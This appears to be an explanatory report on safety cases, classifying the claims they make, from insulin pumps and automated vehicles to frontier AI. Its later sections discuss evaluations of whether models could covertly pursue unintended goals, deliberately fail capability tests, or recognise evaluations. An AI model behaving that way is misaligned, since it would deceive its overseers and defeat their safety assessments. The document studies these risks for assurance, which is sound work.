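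British nuclear regulation uses yet another division. The regulator's principles ask for "production excellence" and for independent "confidence-building" measures. *Compliance with Standards or Claim-based Justification?* describes a case for smart instruments in which compliance with a standard met the first requirement. For the second, assessors examined the instruments' accuracy, reliability and possible vulnerabilities. The term "confidence-building" is easy to misread because it covers much of what Hawkins and colleagues exclude from a confidence argument. They would put claims about an instrument's accuracy, for example, in the safety argument.

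#### Types of evidence

Nair and colleagues reviewed 218 studies to produce a taxonomy of the evidence that developers provide for safety certification. Its categories include specifications of hazard causes and test results. The taxonomy is useful for planning what evidence to collect, or for checking whether a submission lacks a common type of document.

A classification of evidence cannot replace a classification of claims, because the same type of evidence, and even the same document, can support different claims. A test report that a pump refused every excessive dose could support both a product claim about overdoses and a compliance claim about a clause that requires the test. A report that the tests caught every fault the engineers had deliberately put into the pump's program would support confidence in the testing.

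#### A structure for automated vehicles

Loba and colleagues set out to organise a whole argument so that outside assessors can follow it. They work at the Technical University of Braunschweig, the vehicle manufacturer MAN and the inspection company TÜV SÜD. They derived ten requirements for the structure, eight from published work and two from their own experience of writing and assessing safety arguments.

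The top claim is the absence of unreasonable risk. They prefer this to "the vehicle is safe" because the public may take "safe" to mean that there is no risk at all. The argument beneath has these main parts:

- A contextualization argument explains the vehicle, where and how it will operate, and the terms its developers use.
- A product argument shows that the vehicle meets agreed limits on risk, both in overall statistics and in particular traffic scenarios.
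- A process argument shows that the organisation is capable of developing such a vehicle. Arguments about meeting standards (conformity) and laws (compliance) support it.
- A soundness argument explains how the authors dealt with uncertainty in the argument as a whole.

Confidence arguments for individual steps remain at their assurance claim points. In the soundness argument, the authors explain why they chose those points and why the confidence arguments are together sufficient. They can also cover independent reviews and the search for defeaters. Loba and colleagues call an argument sound if experts judge that its authors have sufficiently reduced the remaining uncertainty. This standard is looser than that of Barrett and colleagues, who set a credibility threshold in advance.

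The contextualization argument covers material that other schemes leave at the edge of the diagram, such as what an abbreviation means or which roads a vehicle will use. Safety case writers often know these things so well that they forget to write them down, and an assessor from outside the company may then misunderstand a true claim.

Loba and colleagues' decision to place conformity and compliance under process is less convincing, and they acknowledge that it departs from earlier work. They want engineers to trace each requirement in a standard or law to a decision about the development process, which suits requirements about how development is done. But a law that required the vehicle to stop within a certain distance would be about the product, and evidence that the vehicle met it would fit better in the product argument.

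The structure also inherits the conflict over process claims. Loba and colleagues cite Luo and colleagues among their sources for dividing the risk argument into product and process. They also adopt a rule, quoted from Hawkins's 2025 report, that everything in a risk argument must have a direct role in the causal chain to a hazard. Safety policies and staff training have no such role in Hawkins's sense, yet they are in the process half of the risk argument. Loba and colleagues apply the rule when they discuss how the product argument deals with hazards, and limiting it to that argument would remove the contradiction.

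The proposal draws on a detailed GSN model from a German project on automated transport between logistics centres, but the paper describes only the model's main principles. The paper shows that developers can organise an argument this way, but does not test whether assessors understand such an argument better or find more of its faults. Loba and colleagues plan to use their requirements to look for weaknesses in other published arguments.

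## Safety arguments for machine-learned systems

Automated vehicles usually recognise pedestrians with a machine-learned model. Developers collect images, label the people in them, and run an algorithm that adjusts the model until its answers match the labels closely enough. Nobody writes a rule for recognising a person, so there is no rule to check the model against. The images are used in development but also shape what the finished model does, so it is hard to say whether a claim about them concerns the process or the product.

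*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a method for building a safety case for a machine-learned component. The method is mainly for models that learn from labelled examples before use. It uses the assurance claim point from the 2011 insulin pump paper, whose first author was also Hawkins.

### Measurable requirements

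In one of their examples, a car's object detection component has to identify pedestrians on or close to a crossing, in their correct position, when the car is 50 metres away. Engineers translate this into requirements that they can measure in the model's output:

- It locates the specified feature in each image to within 5 pixels.
- It identifies any person in the defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93.
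- It performs as required across a defined range of lighting conditions.
- It identifies people whatever their pose relative to the camera.

A detector could meet all four and still be dangerous, because none of them covers, for example, a child half hidden behind a parked van. The accuracy figure also needs a careful definition. If it means the share of images classified correctly, and 95 per cent of the images contain nobody, a detector that never reported anyone would score 0.95. Hawkins and colleagues warn against relying too much on any single measure.

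They describe a "semantic gap" between what people intend and the written requirements, and think that even a credible set of concrete requirements is very hard to write for an open environment. Developers often let the data define the task instead, which is a serious problem for rare events such as accidents because the data contain few examples of them. Nobody can fully state the condition under which a learned detector reports a pedestrian, whereas the designers of the A320's landing logic could state the condition that it tested.

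### Six stages

AMLAS has six stages, each with an argument pattern for developers to complete. The table classifies the main claim at each stage by its subject and role.

| Stage | Main claim | Subject | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The component meets the safety requirements that the vehicle's engineers gave it | Product | Supports the vehicle's safety directly |
| 2. Requirements | The measurable requirements preserve the intent of the original ones | Requirements, compared with the vehicle's needs | Justifies relying on the measurements |
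| 3. Data | The data are sufficient | Process and product | Supports trust in the model, at an assurance claim point |
| 4. Learning | The developers built the model in a suitable way | Mainly process | Supports trust in the model, at an assurance claim point |
| 5. Verification | The model meets each measurable requirement on new data | Product | Supports the component's safety directly |
| 6. Deployment | The component still meets its requirements inside the vehicle and in use | Product | Supports the vehicle's safety directly |

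The first stage assumes that the vehicle's engineers gave the component the right requirements. Support for that assumption belongs in the safety case for the whole vehicle, much as DO-178C leaves hazards to a separate safety process.

The fourth stage includes claims about both process and product. Developers argue that they chose a suitable type of model, tuned it properly and followed an appropriate process, and they record their reasons in a log. They also make a product claim, that the model passed their own tests.

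### Data that shape the product

Hawkins and colleagues attach the data argument at an assurance claim point because it increases confidence in the model. That placement suits some of the data better than the rest. Their claim that the data are sufficient covers three sets:

- **Development data**, which the developers use to train the model.
- **Internal test data**, which the developers use to compare candidate models.
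- **Verification data**, which a separate team uses to look for failures and keeps hidden from the developers.

If the development data contains no pedestrians at night, the finished detector may miss people in the dark, which can cause a collision. The same gap in the verification data does not change the detector's behavior, but it is a reason to doubt the test results because the verification team may not discover the weakness. A gap in the internal test data can affect the product by leading the developers to select the wrong model, though this effect is smaller than that of a gap in the development data.

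There is therefore a good case for including a claim about the development data in the main safety argument. Training images shape a model somewhat as source code shapes an executable program, and changing them can change what the car does. But nobody can work out what a model will do with a given input by inspecting its training images, as an engineer can by reading a program's source code. Hawkins and colleagues accept that data alone cannot guarantee a safe model, and ask only that the data be good enough to make one possible.

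The safety argument could state what the development data contain, and the confidence argument could explain how people collected and labelled them. This division is not always clear. AMLAS requires developers to consider four properties of the data, and the usual evidence differs between properties.

| Property | Example | Ways to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The camera position represents the one on the vehicle | Compare the images with the vehicle and its surroundings |
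| Completeness | The images cover all times of day and specified types of lighting | Look for missing combinations of conditions |
| Accuracy | Each label marks the pedestrian's edge nearest the road | Have experts check a sample, or examine how the labellers worked |
| Balance | No important group or condition is badly underrepresented | Count the images in each group |

For accuracy, a developer may have to rely on a process claim, such as that at least three people agreed on each label. The labelling process can matter a great deal. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of a model for eye disease whose errors fell by 30 per cent when specialists settled their disagreements through adjudication instead of a majority vote. Better labels can improve the model if developers train on them, but only improve the measurement of its performance if developers use them just for testing.

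A careful process can also produce unsuitable data. In the data used to develop a DeepMind model for predicting acute kidney failure, 93.6 per cent of patients were male, although doctors would use the model for both sexes. Auditors might find nothing wrong with how the hospital records were collected.

Developers usually cannot collect a complete dataset. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a model that recognises 43 kinds of road sign. Seven times of day, seven types of weather and eight levels of obstruction give 43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 combinations, and a single image of each would cover little of the variation in streets and cameras. They ask developers to identify the missing combinations and explain why the gaps are acceptable. Some gaps are unavoidable because, for example, nobody can safely collect many images of young children running in front of fast cars.

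### Testing and deployment

Independence between developers and testers matters even more for machine-learned systems than for conventional software. If developers see the verification data, they can train a model to handle those images without fixing the general weakness. A claim that the verification team kept its data secret is a process claim, but if it is false, the test results are much weaker evidence of safety.

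Learned models can also fail at isolated points. In one example, a model that predicts stopping distances behaves safely at every tested combination of weather conditions except three, and the testers need more data around those points to find the limits of each unsafe region. Formal proof avoids sampling, but the property it establishes may not be the one that matters for safety. For example, a proof that a model's output stays the same when every pixel changes by less than 0.06 is little evidence of how the model performs in rain.

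At the deployment stage, engineers design the vehicle to tolerate the model's mistakes. For example, if a detector is right in 80 per cent of images, the car can compare several consecutive images and accept the majority result. With five images and independent errors, the majority would be right about 94 per cent of the time. But a pedestrian in dark clothing may be hard to see in all five, and if the errors always occur together, the figure remains 80 per cent. As with the missile's two interlock handlers, the benefit depends on a separate claim that the errors are independent.

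The engineers can also have the system monitor the conditions that the argument assumes. If the developers trained and tested the detector only in daylight, the car can measure the light and return control to the driver when it gets too dark. The handover is then safe only if the driver is ready to take control.

### Later work on vehicles

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to an emergency brake that reacts to pedestrians. The paper counts 34 safety documents and other items of evidence that the method produces for a single component.

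ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, describes properties of AI systems that developers can use to support a product claim, the "absence of unreasonable risk". According to ISO's summary of the draft, the supporting framework covers the whole life cycle, including data quality, design measures against failures, and verification. The standard focuses on machine learning but gives no details for particular methods such as deep neural networks. BSI's *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025) works through an example for object detection, the same task as in AMLAS.

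### Models without a fixed purpose

The developers of a pedestrian detector can start from the hazards of a car, but those of a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, do not know what systems other people will build with it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) argues that it is particularly hard to predict whether and how such models will cause harm, because their workings are opaque and their uses open-ended. It also argues that developers can already write rudimentary safety cases, but that cases for future models will probably need significant research breakthroughs.

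Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, propose a structure with four connected arguments:

- an ethics argument, about how safety trades off against values such as fairness and human autonomy
- a system argument, about the hazards and controls of the whole system, including the people who oversee it
- an argument for purpose-specific models, based on AMLAS
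- an argument for general-purpose models, based on their capabilities, the safeguards around them, and evidence such as evaluations and attempts to break those safeguards

They object to judging a model's capabilities apart from its surroundings. A model that could help a novice make a biological weapon causes that harm only if somebody wants to use it that way and has the necessary materials. "The model lacks capability C" and "This deployment is acceptably safe" are therefore product claims about different products. A deployment may be safe even if its model is very capable, and a model that passes every test for dangerous capabilities may still give a patient bad medical advice.

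### An inability argument

Many early safety cases for general-purpose models argue that a model is not capable enough to cause a particular kind of severe harm. In 2025, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published such a case for the model Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) sets out its structure. Write:

- H for "the model can cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend"
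- S for "the model is as good at stealth as the best humans"
- A for "the model has enough situational awareness", meaning knowledge of what it is and of the circumstances it is in

The argument has two premises:

1. If H is true, then S and A are both true.
2. S is false or A is false.

It follows deductively that H is false.

The conclusion and the second premise are product claims. The first premise describes what any model would need to cause this harm, so it is not about Gemini or how Google built it. This premise plays the same role as premise W in the insulin pump argument, which connected the five hazards to the pump's safety. Published research and Google DeepMind's own analysis of possible threats support it. If a model could cause severe harm without stealth, the conclusion would not follow.

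The evidence for the second premise is a set of evaluations on proxy tasks, which stand in for the real abilities. Concluding that the model lacks the ability because it failed these tasks requires a confidence argument. That argument would have to show that the tasks resemble real stealth, that the testers got the best performance they could from the model, and that the model did not fail on purpose. A safety argument for an insulin pump does not need the last claim, because a pump cannot recognise a test and underperform deliberately.

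The reviewers praise the case for stating its structure and some of its possible defeaters unusually clearly, and for avoiding the harder problem of proving that the model has the right goals. But the argument holds only until the model can pass the proxy tasks, after which its developers need a different one.

### Anthropic's argument about misalignment

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) combines more types of claim. One part concerns misalignment, roughly the possibility that a model acts on goals its developers did not intend. The table classifies some of its numbered claims.

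| Claim, in shortened form | Classification |
|---|---|
| 1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Product claim about inability |
| 3.1. Experience with earlier models suggests that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is unlikely | Product claim, by comparison with earlier products |
| 3.3. The training processes used are somewhat unlikely to have produced such misalignment | Process claim that directly supports a product claim |
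| 3.4. Such misalignment is unlikely, given an assessment of the models | Product claim |
| 5. Catastrophic harm from certain other kinds of misalignment is likely to be mitigated | Product claim about the wider system |
| 7. The analysis of threats is sufficient | Confidence claim |

Claim 7 corresponds to the claim that an insulin pump's hazard list is complete. Claim 3.3 breaks the strict rule for product arguments because it uses a fact about development as direct evidence for a claim about the model. The rule is harder to defend for learned systems because their behaviour comes from training and an inspector cannot simply read it from the finished product.

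Claims 3.1 to 3.4 support claim 3, that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". Each alone justifies only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can justify "very unlikely" if they would not all be wrong for the same reason. For example, if Anthropic's tests cannot detect a certain kind of misalignment, they may have missed it in earlier models as well as in the new ones. Claims 3.1 and 3.4 would then fail together, just as verification and testing can both fail when they are based on the same misunderstood specification.

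One of several limitations Anthropic lists is that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes, which could weaken both claim 1 and claim 3.4. The report also includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model, of the assessment. If the reviewer is the model under assessment, or closely resembles it, its approval adds little confidence that the assessed model is not misaligned.

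### Estimating confidence in such cases

Barrett and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0 to an inability argument about cyber misuse and tried to estimate confidence in its top claim. They found this confidence hard to quantify, but trying to quantify it can improve the safety case.

To estimate the probabilities at the bottom of the argument, Barrett and colleagues replaced human experts with language models in a Delphi exercise, in which participants give separate estimates, see the others' answers and reasons, and revise their own. They wanted to make the estimates easier to reproduce and explain. But models with similar training may share mistakes, so they could agree every time and still be wrong. Barrett and colleagues also propose a way to decide which defeaters to investigate first, and consider how to explain confidence to the executives who decide whether to release a model.

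### METR's reviews

Outside reviewers can also judge whether an argument deserves confidence. In May, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6, and any less capable Anthropic model, posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research and development.

METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate, so it considered the product claim true but the confidence claim false. Anthropic relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. The survey had a small sample and coarse questions, and Anthropic counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate AI research before automating it completely. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because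 of later evidence, including METR's own evaluations and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

#### A disputed factor of two

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

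*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic stated publicly in August that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the report. It gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

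Anthropic gave METR far more information than the public had. Brinsa reports that from 12 August to 29 October METR received benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal measurements from training and interviews with researchers. METR also received the company's analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work and forecasts for a future model. It neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's description of the access as "unprecedented".

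Even with this access, the answer was imprecise. Most of the team judged that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. Their main benchmark analysis gave a factor of 1.9, and the result ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about task difficulty.

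#### Evidence that readers cannot see

Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a companion to the November review, it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

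In a GSN diagram, the redacted items would be solutions that the reader cannot see. The reader has to replace them with process claims about the reviewer, METR, such as that its staff are competent and independent and interpreted the data sensibly. Brinsa quotes METR's admission that readers must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), an October review for METR, assessed the misalignment argument using only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions during the company's check. Readers could see the whole review, but the reviewers had much less evidence to test Anthropic's claims.

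### What company policies ask for

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Google DeepMind include safety cases in their safety frameworks. A safety case calls for a product claim, but its author can support that claim with any mixture of arguments. ISO/PAS 8800 likewise directs vehicle developers towards a product claim, and gives more guidance on the supporting evidence.

Anthropic's threshold for accelerated research calls for something else. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the two conditions in the policy that took effect in July:

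1. Anthropic observes or expects overall progress in capabilities to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the work.
2. The increase is plausibly due to AI automating R&D, and not to more computing power or other inputs.

A statement that the company has met these conditions is a process claim about how fast its research is going and why. It does not imply that any particular model is dangerous, so METR could consistently accept that the risk was low and still think that Anthropic might have crossed the threshold. "We have not crossed the threshold" is also a compliance claim, since its truth depends on the wording of a policy. Because that wording includes "or expects", a company can meet the first condition before its measurements reach two.

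Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concluded from the published version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. A few days earlier, Anthropic had said in a securities filing only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
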